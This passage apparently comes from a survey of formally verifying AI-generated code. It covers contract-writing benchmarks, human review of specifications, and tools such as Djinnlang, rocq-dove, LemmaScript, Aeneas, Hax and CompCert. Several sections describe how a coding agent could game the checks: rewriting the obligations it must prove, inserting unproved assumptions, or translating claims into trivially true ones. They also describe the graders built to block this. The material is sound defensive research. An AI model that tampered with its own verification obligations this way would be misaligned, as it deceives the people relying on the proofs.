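|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition forbids repeated elements | Code that mishandles repeats can pass | Incomplete | Unsound |
| Precondition allows unsorted lists | Correct code can fail | Unsound | Incomplete |
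| Postcondition accepts any position of `k` | Code that returns a later position can pass | Unsound | Unsound |
| Postcondition leaves out the answer −1 | Correct code fails | Incomplete | Incomplete |

Under Ye and colleagues' definitions, "unsound" always marks the dangerous direction. A single verdict per contract hides the difference between the rows. *Spec-Harness* (2026), which scores preconditions and postconditions separately for Java programs, reports that most benchmarks give only a single verdict.

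Ye and colleagues gave models 189 programming tasks in Lean. Their evaluator first tries to prove that the model's contract is sound and complete relative to a reference contract that people had checked. If it can't, it searches for a counterexample with tests, including inputs that violate the precondition and outputs that violate the postcondition. The best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote a sound and complete contract in 52.3% of tasks and correct code in 72.6%. Postconditions were generally harder to write than preconditions, and showing the models a correct program helped little or made their contracts worse.

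Agarwal and colleagues tested contracts on concrete cases instead of using reference contracts. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and extended Verus to check whether a contract accepts a given case. Codeforces contestants can "hack" one another by submitting inputs designed to break a rival's program. Those inputs, and the wrong answers they produced, make good tests for contracts that accept too much. A model could use Verus, its documentation and three sample cases, with a limit of 75 minutes and \$2.50 per problem. Its contract had to handle every hidden case correctly.

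Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, and many of their failures were obvious because the contracts didn't compile. Contracts that accept invalid inputs or incorrect outputs are more worrying. If Agarwal and colleagues had tested only whether a contract accepts valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 77% instead of 58%.

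Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty contract and every input had one correct answer. The same model solved 153 of them in Python, so the difficulty of the problems does not fully explain these failures. Stating what makes an answer correct evidently takes a different skill from writing a program that computes it.

Agarwal and colleagues' success rates are far below the 98.2% that Faria and colleagues report for Dafny, but Faria's models annotated finished programs, whereas Agarwal's started from contest problems in English. Contest problems are unusually precise, and an ordinary request to a coding agent specifies much less, so Agarwal's rates may be optimistic for everyday work, at least for models of that generation. On the other hand, they treat all four faults in the table as failures, and only two of the four let incorrect code pass.

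Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*. They asked models to write Rocq contracts for 164 short Python problems, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28%. To pass, a contract had to compile, and a model then had to prove in Rocq that the contract accepted every correct test case, about 756 per problem. Many good contracts fail because the model can't find a proof. Only 30% of the team's own carefully reviewed, human-written contracts passed the same test for correct cases. The 28% therefore measures automated proof more than contract writing. The team's check for contracts that accept wrong outputs is lenient, because it attempts a proof only when a model first judges that the contract accepts the wrong output.

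Bursuc and colleagues used models to translate many of their specifications between Dafny, Verus and Lean, and filtered the results by having a model compare each translation with its source. They later inspected a random sample of programs that had passed verification, five for each combination of language and problem source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. All the programs were correctly verified, but some solved a different task from the one intended.

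### How well people read specifications

If the best model tested on contest problems gets about one contract in five wrong, a lot depends on whether the reviewer catches the errors. There is less evidence about reviewers than about models. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were easy for people to interpret, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

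Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 people. They used signal temporal logic, a language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as a robot's distance from an obstacle. Each participant saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification for the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

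This is close to what a contract reviewer does, with plans in place of programs. Participants were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among three answers. They were mostly right when the specification was good and mostly wrong when it allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one plan that wins and then stop. A reviewer who checks only that the intended program satisfies a contract makes the same mistake and will approve `Largest` without `r in a`.

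Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but the 13 who rated themselves most familiar with the subject were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Writing the formulas out in English made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred it. Each specification had only 17 to 49 symbols.

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested researchers and students who had already met linear temporal logic, a related language that adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Researchers misread 15% of formulas and students 23–24%. When they translated English into formulas, researchers got 28% wrong and students 47%. Having a model write the specification and a person read it therefore at least gives the person the easier task.

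The errors often involved small words. "Red until Green" requires Green to happen eventually, but half of one group of 57 students thought Red could go on forever. When writing formulas, people most often left out "always", so a rule meant for the whole run covered only a single moment. Some people also wrote a vacuous specification, as models do, by requiring Red to hold forever until it stops holding, which nothing can satisfy.

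The tendency to approve probably carries over to people reviewing Dafny contracts, but the 45% does not, because the contracts don't use temporal operators and a real reviewer has tools and more time. Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data from questions about whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. Correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every condition except one, in which the sequences violated the formula. Siu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments that found the bias with Z, a specification language that has no temporal operators.

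### Aids to review

Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example runs next to a specification, and Agarwal and colleagues' executable contracts make this practical for programs. If a contract accepts 9 as the largest element of 3, 8, 5, a reviewer can see the fault without understanding a quantifier. But the method depends on someone choosing a revealing example, and Agarwal and colleagues found that hacks exposed faults that the official tests missed.

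Asking a model to judge the contract is easier but less reliable. When GPT-5.3 Codex reviewed its own contracts, it approved 49 of 191 that compiled but had failed a concrete test.

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) had tried a more structured method two years earlier. Its system takes a program, its contract and an English description, and runs six checks that they agree with one another. In one check, Dafny verifies the program against the contract. In the other five, GPT-4 rebuilds one item from another, and the system compares the rebuilt version with the original. For a function like `Largest`, it would have GPT-4 write a contract from the English description alone, then have Dafny try to prove that the new contract is equivalent to the original. It compares programs by running them on five inputs, and descriptions by asking GPT-4 whether they mean the same.

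Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs and four faulty variants of each. Dafny by itself accepted all 240 faulty variants because each program still satisfied its contract. Clover rejected all of them. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs when it ran each check once, and 52 when it allowed ten attempts.

When the contract was weakened, rebuilding the program from it exposed only 26 of 60 faults, while rebuilding the contract from the English description exposed all 60. The first check presumably missed faults because GPT-4 inferred the intended function from what was left of the contract. Clover thus shifts much of what a person must check from the contract to the description, which is easier to read but has to be right. In the example of the deviations, a description that says "return the largest element" agrees with both the contract and the code, so Clover would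 find no inconsistency.

Clover also needs a description precise enough to determine one output for every input, and the first version handled only single functions without helpers. Another dataset contains 50 programs that people translated by hand from Python, and these limits excluded 17 of them. Clover rejected nine of the remaining 33. Six of those nine were faulty, including one with a trivial postcondition, so checks of this kind can find mistakes that human authors missed.

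Another option is to make the formal text readable. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, built Astrogator for Ansible, a language for configuring servers. Astrogator expresses the user's request in a formal query language that resembles English and uses the same concepts as the request. The user confirms the query, and a verifier then checks symbolically that the generated program does what the query specifies. On 21 tasks, the verifier verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%.

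Those percentages describe the verifier, not the user's judgement of the query. Siu and colleagues' result for formulas written out in English is a reason for caution, although Astrogator's queries describe familiar actions instead of spelling out logical symbols. Even a query that the user has read correctly can leave things out. Councilman and colleagues write $\mathcal{U}$ for the set of programs the user would accept and $[\![s]\!]$ for the set that satisfies the query $s$. If $s$ faithfully reflects a good description, they expect

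$$\mathcal{U} \subseteq [\![s]\!]$$

The verifier establishes that the generated program is in $[\![s]\!]$, but the program may still be outside $\mathcal{U}$. In their example, a request to create a file at a certain path doesn't mention the file's owner or permissions, so a query that matches the request exactly will accept a file that anyone can read.

Tools such as Philipp's can search for assumptions and external code. Vx's built-in `-audit` option lists trusted statements with their positions in the source. For Kumar's sample program, which calls `c_buffer`, it prints seven lines, which name the C function, the unproved claim about its result, three blocks of code that the compiler can't fully check, and two assumptions. A final line counts the trusted code in the libraries that the program uses, and another option lists that code in full. Developers can also forbid trusted code in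 a chosen package, so that an update that introduces any causes an error.

The audit list helps only if the reader examines each entry. Any Vx file can declare a C function "safe", and ordinary code can then call it without special marking. Kumar did this with the C function that runs shell commands. The audit lists the declaration, but the calls look like any others. The list also leaves out the compiler, its runtime system and the files that describe the hardware. It omits ordinary postconditions too, because the compiler has proved them, so a reviewer still has to read the outermost contract separately.

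## How can a fixed translator write the obligations instead of the model?

If a model writes the outermost contract, someone has to read it. A fixed translator can write the contract instead, starting from a text that people can judge more easily. In Djinnlang that text is a short specification, and in a tool called rocq-dove it is an existing program. The model then supplies only code and proofs.

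### Djinnlang: one answer for every input

Henniger and colleagues designed Djinnlang so that programmers write constraints and never write executable code. The specification of `Largest` takes five lines:

```
func Largest(a: seq<int>) -> r: int
requires |a| >= 1:
    r in a
    for x in a:
        x <= r
```

The `for` line is not a loop. It means that `x <= r` holds for every element `x` of the list, and the order of the constraints makes no difference. A translator called `djinnc` turns the specification into Dafny text like this (with simplified names):

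```
ghost predicate Pre(a: seq<int>) { |a| >= 1 }
ghost predicate Spec(a: seq<int>, r: int)
{ Pre(a) && r in a && forall x | x in a :: x <= r }

lemma Unambiguous(a: seq<int>, o1: int, o2: int)
  requires Spec(a, o1) && Spec(a, o2)
  ensures o1 == o2
{ /* model writes a proof */ }

lemma Exists(a: seq<int>)
  requires Pre(a)
  ensures exists r: int :: Spec(a, r)
{ /* model writes a proof */ }

function Largest(a: seq<int>): int
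  requires Pre(a)
{ /* model writes the code */ }

lemma Correct(a: seq<int>)
  requires Pre(a)
  ensures Spec(a, Largest(a))
{ /* model writes a proof */ }
```

`Pre` and `Spec` restate the programmer's lines in Dafny, which uses them only in proofs. Each lemma is an obligation. In longer programs, `djinnc` also emits obligations for any extra postconditions the programmer declares and for calls to functions with preconditions.

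`Correct` is the usual requirement that the code meets its specification. `Unambiguous` and `Exists` concern the specification alone. Write $pre(x)$ for the preconditions on an input $x$, and $q(x, o)$ for the constraints that relate $x$ to an output $o$. The unambiguity obligation is

$$\forall x, o_1, o_2,\quad pre(x) \land q(x, o_1) \land q(x, o_2) \implies o_1 = o_2$$

and the existence obligation is

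$$\forall x,\quad pre(x) \implies \exists o,\; q(x, o)$$

Together they mean that every permitted input has exactly one correct output. For `Largest`, suppose $o_1$ and $o_2$ both satisfy the constraints. Since $o_1$ is in the list and $o_2$ is at least as large as every element, $o_1 \leq o_2$. The same argument in reverse gives $o_2 \leq o_1$, so they are equal. An output exists because every non-empty list of integers has a largest element.

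If the programmer forgets `r in a`, both 8 and 9 satisfy the constraints for the list 3, 8, 5, so the unambiguity obligation fails and reveals the omission even if no reader notices it. Constraints that contradict each other fail the existence obligation. However, a vacuous contract passes both obligations, and so does a specification that describes the wrong function, such as the largest element when the user wanted the largest deviation.

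Contracts often allow more outputs than their writers intended. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to 3,910 existing Dafny methods. The tool generates a small program that calls a method twice with the same input, then uses Dafny to try to prove that the results agree. Dafny reasons about each call only from the contract, so the proof succeeds only if the contract allows at most one output. If the proof fails, the tool searches for a second implementation that also satisfies the contract and an input on which the two implementations return different results.

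Many of these methods came from a benchmark whose makers had asked a model to write one strong and one weak specification for each problem. Among the benchmark's single-method files, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong allowed more than one output. One method was supposed to count the rungs to add to a ladder, but its only postcondition was that the result not be negative, so a body that always returned 0 passed verification.

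People had labelled a smaller dataset of 218 methods by hand. Silva and colleagues disagreed with 20 of those labels. In 19 of these cases, people had labelled a specification as strong although it allowed several outputs. Some of those 19 specifications may be harmless, because a task can have more than one right answer.

Djinnlang programmers have to choose one answer even in those cases. A Sudoku grid may have many solutions, so Henniger and colleagues' Sudoku specification requires the one that comes first in numerical order. Error messages also need exact wording, one place where the researchers would like to relax the rule.

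Stating the same requirement in several ways can expose some mistakes in the specification itself, so Henniger and colleagues encourage programmers to do this. In one of their examples, a function converts a number to text, and a constraint uses the remainder after division by 10 to determine each digit. If a programmer types 100 instead of 10, the faulty line contradicts a separate constraint that no character may come after "9", and the existence proof fails.

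Djinnlang specifications are meant to help readers who don't know formal logic by looking like ordinary code, but the resemblance can also mislead them. An `if` without an `else` leaves the output unconstrained when the condition is false, whereas in ordinary code it would mean "do nothing". Henniger and colleagues evaluated the language on example programs but did not test how accurately people read it.

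### Why `djinnc` translates the specification twice

An ordinary coding agent works in a directory that contains the translator's output and fills in the blanks. The agent could make its job easier by editing the statements it has to prove. If it changed the body of `Spec` to `r == 0`, a function that always returned 0 would satisfy all three lemmas.

To prevent this, `djinnc` checks finished work in four steps:

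1. It translates the programmer's specification again and uses the new definitions, so an altered or outdated copy has no effect.
2. It searches the agent's file for `assume`, `{:axiom}` and similar text that would make Dafny accept a claim without proof.
3. It checks that every obligation appears in the file word for word, apart from whatever the agent has written between the braces.
4. It runs Dafny, with a limit of 120 seconds per obligation.

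Comparing the text avoids having to decide whether two differently worded statements mean the same thing, which can require a proof. The comparison also rejects harmless rewording, but the agent can restore the original text.

Silva and colleagues protect their certificates in a similar way. Their validator blanks out the regions where a tool, person or model may write, then checks that the rest matches a freshly generated template byte for byte.

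### Three benchmarks and a translator that compiles itself

Henniger and colleagues tried Djinnlang on a Sudoku solver, a compressor that replaces repeated text with references to earlier copies, and an interpreter for a small programming language. Models had drafted the three specifications, and the researchers checked them carefully. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each wrote all three programs and proved all 256 obligations without changing a specification.

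In table cells with two figures, Claude's comes first. Proof lines and cost are for the first version that passed, and running time is for the version after one round of optimisation.

| Program | Specification lines | Obligations | Proof lines | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 | 61 | 929 / 348 | \$51 / \$4.31 | Hard puzzles: 0.13 s / 47.84 s |
| Compressor | 81 | 63 | 2,339 / 206 | \$236 / \$8.87 | 4 MB of text: 0.63 s / 25.63 s |
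| Interpreter | 166 | 132 | 655 / 395 | \$73 / \$3.02 | A billion steps: 18.5 s / 189.3 s |

Including optimisation, Claude took about 21 hours and cost \$1,026, while GPT-6 Astra took 33 minutes and cost \$47. The researchers estimated these costs from list prices and warn that the totals aren't directly comparable, because the two agents' logs record different charges.

The obligations cover only the relation between inputs and outputs, so they do not limit time or memory. Both solvers in the table satisfy the same specification, yet Claude's was almost 370 times faster on hard puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's first verified compressor ran out of stack memory and crashed on all three timed inputs. A verified program can also leak a secret through its running time, as Henniger and colleagues point out.

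They also wrote a specification of `djinnc` in Djinnlang itself, with some supporting Dafny and C#. It has 4,088 lines and produces 2,106 obligations. To get started, they had a model write a temporary translator in Python and checked its output by hand. A second model then wrote 4,715 lines of implementation and 31,823 lines of proof. The program regenerated its own obligations byte for byte and checked its own proofs. The work took several days and 1.4 billion tokens, or about \$1,950 at list prices. Four obligations in early drafts were unprovable because the specification was wrong.

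This proof shows that `djinnc` emits the Dafny text that its specification requires. Someone still has to read the specification and decide whether that text means what a Djinnlang programmer would expect.

If the model finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the programmer sees only a timeout and may not be able to tell whether the specification is impossible to satisfy, the proof is hard, or the model is too weak. This did not happen with any of the four programs.

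### rocq-dove: deriving the obligation from a program

When the source is itself a program, nobody needs to write a new specification. Theorem's *lf-lean*, published by a verification company in February 2026, applies this idea to translation from Rocq to Lean. It works in five steps:

1. A tool called rocq-dove reads the Rocq source and generates the theorem that any valid translation must satisfy.
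2. A model writes the Lean translation.
3. An existing tool, rocq-lean-import, converts the compiled Lean back into Rocq.
4. The model writes a Rocq proof that the original and the re-imported version are equivalent.
5. A grader checks that the proof is valid, proves the required theorem and uses no unsupported assumptions.

If $S$ is the Rocq source and $C$ the Lean translation, the obligation is

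$$S \cong \mathit{import}(C)$$

where $\cong$ is a form of equivalence that Theorem calls typewise isomorphism. The round trip is necessary because a theorem in Rocq can compare only Rocq terms. It also adds the importer to the trusted computing base, since a fault there could make the proof apply to something other than the Lean code. Otherwise the arrangement is Rinard's credible compilation with a model as the compiler and the model's proof as the certificate.

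The grader has to rule out one more way to cheat. Suppose the Rocq source leaves the real numbers undefined and states axioms about them, including that at least one exists. A model could define the reals in Lean as an empty set, keep the axioms, and use the resulting contradiction to prove any equivalence.

#### Why ordinary isomorphism is too weak

Requiring the two versions to be equal would be too strict. Even within Rocq, identical definitions of a data type in different files count as different types. Mathematicians usually relax equality to isomorphism. Types $A$ and $B$ are isomorphic, written $A \cong B$, if there are functions $to : A \to B$ and $from : B \to A$ that undo each other. A value $a$ in $A$ corresponds to $b$ in $B$ if $to(a) = b$.

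This works for data but not for theorems. Rocq and Lean both treat a proposition as a type whose elements are its proofs. Lean also treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so every true proposition has exactly one element. Any two types with one element are isomorphic, because the functions $to$ and $from$ only have to map each type's single element to the other's. Under this definition, `2 = 2` would be a valid translation of `1 = 1`. Theorem gives the example of a model that translates "my C++ compiler is correct" as `True`. That translation would pass whenever the compiler is correct.

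Typewise isomorphism also compares how the statements are built. Suppose a Rocq type has the form $F(A, B)$, where $F$ builds a new type from two others. A valid translation must have the form $F'(A', B')$ with $A \cong A'$ and $B \cong B'$. In addition, $F$ and $F'$ must agree on every other pair of matching arguments:

$$\forall C, C', D, D',\quad C \cong C' \implies D \cong D' \implies F(C, D) \cong F'(C', D')$$

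The same principle holds for statements about values. The proposition `1 = 1` applies equality to 1 and 1, so its translation must apply equality to two values that correspond to 1. Neither `2 = 2` nor `True` meets this requirement.

The stricter rule also rejects some good translations. In *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean*, Gross (2026), who led the project, calls this a "very big" caveat, explaining that the test pushes models to copy the structure of the Rocq source even where a Lean programmer would write something different.

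#### The lf-lean results

Theorem applied rocq-dove to all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, the first volume of the Software Foundations textbook series. The models translated the definitions and theorem statements, but not the proofs.

Over 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and one depends on 61. Models never succeeded in translating more than nine dependencies at once. Theorem therefore gave them the finished translations of earlier statements, so each task covered only one new statement.

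Models completed 1,237 statements, or 97%, without help. Of the other 39, six were very hard and blocked the remaining 33. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. The results were about 25,000 lines of Lean and 215,000 lines of Rocq proof for a source of about 6,000 lines. Both totals are estimates that exclude duplicate translations in the published data. The proofs are about 36 times as long as the source, but Rocq's kernel checks them.

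Theorem estimates that the same work would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand. It based this on productivity figures from industry and from older verification projects, including seL4 and CompCert, and did not run a direct comparison. The 15 hours cover only the six hard statements, not the time spent building rocq-dove.

### Bringing existing TypeScript and Rust to a verifier

Other translators convert existing code into a form that Dafny, Lean or another proof tool can analyse, without comparing two versions of the program. Someone must then supply the properties to prove.

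#### LemmaScript

LemmaScript does this for TypeScript, the typed form of JavaScript. Nada Amin, one of Djinnlang's designers, built it at the company Midspiral. A person or an agent writes contracts as special comments, such as `//@ requires arr.length > 0`. The tool translates the code and contracts into Dafny or Lean, and the original TypeScript still runs as before.

Midspiral's *LemmaScript (Tech Preview)* describes a generated Dafny file and a copy to which people or models add proofs. The copy must keep every generated line, so a model can't delete or rewrite a contract, although an added line could still introduce an unproved assumption. A script regenerates the files whenever the code changes and rejects any that are out of date. A separate tool helps compare the contracts with a description in plain language, and another generates code that checks preconditions while the program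 runs.

An earlier version of Midspiral's *LemmaScript (Tech Preview)* lists more than 20 case studies. One concerns a meeting scheduler that ranks dates by the score

$$(yes + maybe) \times 1000 + yes$$

The score is meant to rank dates by how many people are available, using "yes" votes to break ties. The developers tried to prove that different vote counts always give different scores, but found that this fails once a date has 1,000 "yes" votes. A date with 1,000 "yes" votes scores 1,001,000, and so does a date with 1,001 "maybe" votes, although more people can attend the second.

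The case studies also show that reviewers still have to read the assumptions. In a library for drawing diagrams, the developers used assumptions to describe TypeScript features that the translator didn't handle. In a web server component that limits how often a user may send requests, the proof assumes that the clock never runs backwards and that the storage handles each update as a single step.

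The translator is also still changing. The scheduler led to four additions and a coding agent's memory manager led to five, all of them new code that an earlier review of the translator did not cover. In the Manifund funding application *making sure that the code ai pushes to the internet is safe*, Amin says that LemmaScript covers only part of TypeScript, that some projects may need restructuring, and that the team still has to develop tools for checking that contracts match what users intended.

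The choice of verifier also affects how hard the proofs are. In the abstract of a talk listed on Meetup, Amin reports that the same LemmaScript problems are almost always easier to prove in Dafny than in Lean, and that some are intractable in Lean.

#### Aeneas and Hax

Aeneas and Hax translate Rust code into languages for writing proofs. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) applies both to code for zero-knowledge virtual machines, which run a program and produce a short proof that it ran correctly. Aeneas starts from a simplified version of the code that a companion tool, Charon, extracts with the help of the Rust compiler. The Lean function that Aeneas produces returns `ok` with a value, `fail` if the Rust code would panic (stop because of an error), or `div` if it would run forever. Hax reads an earlier compiler representation and can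 produce Lean, Rocq or F*.

Neither translator determines what the code should do. Klaus and colleagues wrote some specifications by hand and took others from a library of cryptographic definitions. The two kinds of specification gave guarantees of very different strength.

In one case, they proved that a Rust function called `fold_step` matches the library's definition of polynomial folding. Its inputs include the values $lo = f(x)$ and $hi = f(-x)$ of a polynomial $f$, and a random number $\beta$. The function computes

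$$\frac{lo + hi}{2} + \beta \cdot \frac{lo - hi}{2x} \pmod p$$

where $p$ is a prime and division means multiplication by an inverse. The first term is the part of $f$ with even powers, and the second comes from the part with odd powers. The theorem fixes the output for every permitted input. It also shows that none of the 13 checked arithmetic operations overflows, provided that all inputs are below $p$ and $p^2 \leq 2^{64} - 1$.

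Another function decides how far to shrink the polynomial in each round. An AI prover called Aleph proved two theorems about this function, that its result never exceeds a configured maximum and that it never exceeds the remaining distance to the target size. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy both theorems. Translating the Rust code faithfully into Lean does not reveal this weakness, so someone has to read the theorems. Four other theorems about the function were still unproved when Klaus and colleagues wrote their report.

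The researchers' main practical difficulty was code the tools could not translate. Aeneas could not handle generic functions, which work for many types, or calls to external libraries. Loops needed an explicit argument that they end. The tools and libraries also required different versions of Lean, so the researchers couldn't combine them in one project until the maintainers agreed on common versions.

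When a function would not translate, Klaus and colleagues often rewrote its mathematical core as a simpler Rust program. For example, they derived `fold_step` from a more general function, `fold_matrix`. They describe the two as equivalent, but the Lean proof covers only `fold_step`. A reviewer therefore has to compare `fold_step` with `fold_matrix` by hand, even if the translator is perfect.

Hax, which translates Rust to F*, has drawn stronger criticism. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) built five small cryptographic programs to show differences between Rust code and its F* translation. Each compiles, passes functional tests and goes through Hax without a warning. *The Verification Facade* (2026), a summary from Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, describes 35 unverified translation phases and a proof library that takes 113 operations as given.

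One of the programs depends on how Rust handles overflow. In a debug build, an addition that overflows stops the program, and Hax models addition that way. In a release build, the result wraps around silently. The F* proof shows that the code is correct if its precondition holds and stops otherwise, but a release build can return a wrong answer when the precondition fails. F* requires a proof of the precondition at every call it checks, so the danger comes from unverified callers.

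Another problem affects `while` loops. Unless the programmer supplies a quantity that shrinks on each pass, Hax uses the constant 0 instead. F* then has to prove $0 < 0$ before it can use the loop body, so it can prove nothing useful about what the loop does and can't distinguish a correct loop from one with its condition reversed on that basis. Symbolic Software says changing one line of Hax would fix the default.

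Kobeissi wrote these programs as demonstrations and did not find the faults in deployed code. F* fully accepted three of the five, while the two with `while` loops failed verification for a reason Symbolic Software describes as unrelated. It says projects often accept modules with such loops without full verification. It also found that Hax produces genuine proof obligations for simple arithmetic and for loops with fixed bounds. Klaus and colleagues used only that kind of code.

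Both Kobeissi and Cryspen, the company behind Hax, count the translator as part of the trusted computing base. Two months before Kobeissi's paper, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that Cryspen has to review and test the Hax tools, F* and the Rust compiler. Bhargavan also reported that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified parts of Cryspen's Rust library.

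### Does human review become constant?

Theorem claims that tools like rocq-dove reduce human review from $O(n)$ to $O(1)$ for $n$ tasks. People would review the tool once, and models could then translate any number of programs without further human judgement. How far this holds depends on where the correctness statement comes from.

| System | Source of the specification | What a person reads for each new program |
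|---|---|---|
| Djinnlang | The programmer | The Djinnlang specification |
| rocq-dove | The existing Rocq program | Nothing new, if people already trust that program |
| LemmaScript | Contracts in the TypeScript code | The outermost contracts and any assumptions |
| Aeneas and Hax | Hand-written theorems or a library | The theorems, their preconditions, and any rewritten code |

The claim is sound for translation between languages. Nobody had to write or read a separate correctness statement for any of the 1,276 items in lf-lean. Mistakes in the source carry over, as with any compiler. The claim covers only review, however. People still had to solve the six hardest statements, and difficulty rose sharply once a statement involved 17 or more lines of new code. Larger programs may therefore need more help with proofs until models improve, even if they need no extra review.

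Optimisation can work in the same way, because the old program or its specification defines what the new one must do. Claude made the Djinnlang interpreter about four times faster, which increased the code from 257 to 1,440 lines. The specification stayed at 166 lines, so reviewers had nothing new to read.

Theorem expects the principle to apply more widely, arguing that as software grows, many new features are transformations of existing ones and their correctness follows from what people have already specified. Theorem gives no example of such a feature, and lf-lean consists entirely of translations. A faster version of `Largest` can use the old version as its specification, but a version that returns the largest deviation is supposed to behave differently, so someone has to specify how.

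In Djinnlang, review therefore still grows with the number of programs, and the specifications are not always much shorter than the code. The three benchmarks have 317 lines of specification in total, compared with 1,008 lines of code in Claude's first versions and 335 in GPT-6 Astra's. The specification of `djinnc` is 87% as long as its implementation, partly because Henniger and colleagues deliberately repeated themselves. The saving in review is larger when a model optimises or regenerates the code, since the specification stays the same.

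A general property can also apply to many programs without a new specification for each. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes how engineers used Aeneas and Lean to verify part of Binder, which passes messages between Android programs in Linux. They proved that the code for decoding a message never panics, whatever bytes it receives. They could try to prove the same property of almost any decoder. Like Necula's safety policies, though, the property is weak, since a decoder that rejected every message would satisfy it.

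Even this proof needed some review specific to Binder. Aeneas did not support unions, a way of storing different types of data in the same memory, so the engineers rewrote the code that used them. They also assumed one axiom about the size of data types. Runtime Verification reports that in a later project, on a parser for USB video devices, Aeneas translated the code without such a rewrite.

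## What remains to be trusted after the compiler or verifier has been reviewed?

CompCert best shows how much a verified compiler still leaves to trust, because Monniaux and Boulmé examined it layer by layer and collected the faults found in each. They covered the official releases and two forks, including CompCert-KVX, which adds optimisations and support for the KVX processor.

### CompCert, layer by layer

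CompCert's developers wrote most of it in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. Coq's extractor turns that code into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and the developers link the result with handwritten OCaml. A partly proved front end turns C text into the data structure where the main proof begins. After the stages that proof covers, unproved code expands and prints the assembly instructions, and a toolchain such as gcc's assembles and links them.

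| Layer | What a fault could do | Faults that Monniaux and Boulmé report |
|---|---|---|
| Coq kernel | Let a false theorem through | About one critical bug a year in Coq, none known to have affected CompCert |
| Axioms | Make anything provable, or make the proof describe a function that behaves differently | None |
| Extraction to OCaml | Produce a compiler that differs from the proved one | None that leads to wrong output |
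| Front end | Compile a different program from the one in the file | Two, both in rare cases |
| Formal meaning of C | Make the theorem apply to a slightly different language | A gap in the treatment of bit fields, with no known effect on output |
| Model of the processor | Prove code correct for a processor that doesn't exist | Several wrong lists of registers and one wrong instruction |
| Expanding and printing assembly | Emit the wrong instructions | Most of the bugs, some of which produced wrong code silently |

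The faults in Coq's kernel were mostly in the checks that prevent circular definitions and in two evaluators that its developers had added for speed. A bug in one evaluator let users prove a contradiction by using a data type with more than 255 cases. CompCert uses one of the two evaluators in a few places.

Some of CompCert's axioms are standard principles of logic, which theorists have shown to be consistent with Coq. Others stand for functions written in OCaml, and these are riskier. In Coq, a function called twice with the same argument always returns the same result, but an OCaml function can keep a count of its calls and return a different number each time. Monniaux and Boulmé show that two such calls can then be proved equal in Coq but return different results when the program runs. CompCert's register allocator is one of these OCaml functions, and it keeps a few global variables.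 A proved checker examines each allocation, so this could cause harm only if CompCert ran the allocator twice on the same input and relied on getting the same answer. Monniaux and Boulmé think this unlikely but can't rule it out.

The extractor sometimes has to override OCaml's type system, so an error in it could in theory corrupt memory. CompCert may be the only major project that uses the extractor, which means few other people are testing it.

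A correct proof can apply to the wrong program, as one front-end bug in CompCert shows. The test program had a global array `t` of three bytes and a local array `t` of four. The line declaring the local array also declared another array with the same size as `t`. Under the C standard, `t` here refers to the local array, but CompCert used the global one and made the new array a byte too short. The later stages of compilation faithfully preserved the meaning of the program they received, but that program already differed from the one in the source file.

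CompCert's memory model has a similar gap because it assumes that memory never runs out, so every request for more succeeds. An optimisation proved correct under this assumption could delete a programmer's check for a failed request, although Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does.

The KVX processor has an assembly instruction that reads memory early and returns 0 if the address is invalid. CompCert-KVX's model treated every address outside a C variable as invalid, but the processor checks validity by whole pages of memory. Reading just past the end of an array could therefore return leftover data instead of the 0 specified by the model, and the proofs still succeeded. The developers fixed the model by making the result of such a read undefined.

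CompCert's lists of the registers that certain operations overwrite were wrong on three processor families. This apparently did no harm, because it kept nothing important in those registers. But a developer could have added a common optimisation for small functions, proved it correct, and still obtained a compiler that produced wrong code.

Other faults did produce wrong code. On four processor families, a built-in operation for copying memory mishandled cases where two of its registers were the same, and the resulting program compiled and linked without errors. CompCert also printed the arguments of some multiply-and-add instructions in the wrong order, and CompCert-KVX printed "nand" as "and". These are ordinary programming mistakes in code that nobody had tested case by case. Monniaux and Boulmé remark that researchers have put much effort into removing axioms and the extractor from the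 trusted base, although no such bugs have appeared there.

Random testing has also found bugs in CompCert outside its proved optimisations. The developers of Csmith, a generator of random C programs, reported in 2011 that they had found bugs in CompCert. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post about fuzzing, reports that these were in the unverified front end and that the proved optimisations had none. Another bug, in early versions for PowerPC processors, produced an address offset so large that the assembler rejected it. CompCert-KVX's developers now compile random programs with both gcc and their own compiler and compare the results. Compiling random programs exposed the "nand" mistake.

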